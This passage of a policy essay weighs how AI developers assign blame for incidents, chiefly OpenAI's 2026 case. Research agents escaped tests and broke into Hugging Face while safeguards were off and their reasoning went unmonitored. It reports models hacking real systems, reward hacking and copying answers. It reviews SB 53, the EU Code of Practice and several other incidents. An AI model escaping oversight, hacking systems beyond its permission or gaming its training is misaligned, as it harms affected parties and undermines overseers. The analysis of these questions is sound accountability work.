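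In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, a Tech Policy Press article, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to this language because people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, so the outputs result from human decisions. They argue that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". They prefer "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company can be held responsible. They count 64 days from the first observation of trouble to the shutdown of the last copy of the research model, and list the warnings OpenAI received in between.

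OpenAI's own report supports much of this. The company had turned off some safeguards for the tests, which was sensible because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It already monitored its models' reasoning, but had focused on the models staff used for coding rather than those in research tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. So people had decided where to monitor, and a different decision would probably have helped.

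The timeline in the article is less fair to the staff. Its entry for 27 June gives figures of about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages exchanged on the board. Those figures come from the review by METR and Redwood, which covered 7 to 13 July, so the on-call staff apparently couldn't have seen activity on that scale when they gave their advice. Hindsight bias of this kind can make frontline workers look worse even in an argument against managers. The 64-day count also runs to 29 July, although OpenAI had blocked the hacking test itself by 20 July, after 55 days. The article also calls it "telling" that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms, which assumes the answer to a question still in dispute.

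Talk of misalignment needn't excuse anyone, either. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner can truthfully say the dog did it and still have to explain how he trained it and why the gate was open. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's finding that some models had received rewards after exploiting flaws in their training environment. One had copied an answer it was supposed to work out. An investigator who asked only about managers might miss this, and OpenAI would need to know about it to prevent a repeat. Sabin also notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing. The companies may share a technical problem, or their managers may have taken similar risks.

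Commercial interests can influence which AI system a developer blames. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed the user rather than the tool. OpenAI put most of the responsibility on a prototype that it never intended to release, and stressed that its commercial products have further protections. But it acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, took part in the attack.

The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state is suing the company, not the agents or the staff on call. OpenAI could reply, as it did in its August report, that the combination of events was "rare and unexpected". But the state can point out that an OpenAI team noticed the internet access in May, so its case doesn't rest on hindsight alone.

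### A developer that blamed its process

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool, along with a routine update. The company called this human error, but Boris Cherny, who created the tool, said publicly that no individual was at fault and that a manual step in the release process should have been automated. Software companies apply the same reasoning in blameless reviews.

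Cherny and Babuschkin were both senior enough to influence the process that had failed. Cherny criticized that process, and so accepted some of the fault on his team's behalf, while Babuschkin talked about the newcomer. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because forgetting a step in a release is an accident, whereas the xAI employee deliberately wrote an instruction. People also forgive a mistake more easily when it embarrasses a company than when it injures somebody.

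### Whom the rules make answerable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, holds the developer responsible. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the company, but the act doesn't create a personal penalty for a chief executive who neglects the plan.

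Its whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

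That burden of proof would be useful in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, because the company would have to produce its reasons. But the act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with the power to investigate, not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. A researcher whose employer objects to what they told an evaluator would have trouble relying on the act, even if talking to the evaluator was part of their job. This gap matters more as developers bring more evaluators into their companies.

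The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about who is responsible. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, commits signatories to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level, from the board that oversees them to the managers in charge of each one, and to give those people enough staff, money and authority. This resembles Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance, and it addresses the main weakness of his overseers, their lack of resources.

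Under the code, companies should also have a "healthy risk culture". The signs it lists include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, assessors with enough independence, and incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking. Companies should also not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks. Managers do most of these things, so a newcomer's failure to absorb a culture would be a poor explanation under the code. The code's weakness is that a company could satisfy much of it with documents and surveys, as Central Maine Power could have done with an attendance sheet.

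Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. However, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames for the break-in. Presumably, this is because the act mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market, and this one was an internal prototype. If so, the code's demands for clear responsibility would be weakest for unreleased models, which developers may test with fewer safeguards.

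### Is there a pattern?

| Incident | What the company blamed | What it changed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February 2025 | A newcomer who hadn't absorbed the culture | Reversed the instruction |
| xAI, May 2025 | An employee who evaded review | More review and monitoring, published prompts |
| Amazon, December 2025 | User error | Peer review, training |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | A manual step in the release process | More automation |
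| OpenAI, July 2026 | Misaligned models and weak safeguards | Monitoring, rules for pausing tests |

Three of these five explanations blame an employee or user, but only one invokes culture to blame an employee, so they give little support to the claim that AI developers habitually do this. The companies' remedies usually went further than their explanations, mostly adding checks that would work regardless of the person involved. When a company blames an employee and then changes its review process, it partly admits that the process was at fault.

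None of the four companies publicly identified a senior manager's decision as the cause. This is consistent with the critics' argument, but in the smaller cases there may have been no such decision. The omission is most striking at OpenAI, because somebody there approved the restart of the tests on 7 July.

These five cases are also a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Two come from the same company, and all five became news, which is probably more likely when a company handles an incident clumsily. Developers presumably deal with many more mistakes in private, and may handle them better or worse. The incident reports that SB 53 requires could eventually provide a fairer sample, if California let researchers count the causes in them as Holloway and Johnson did for transport accidents. But the reports would still give the developers' own account of those causes.
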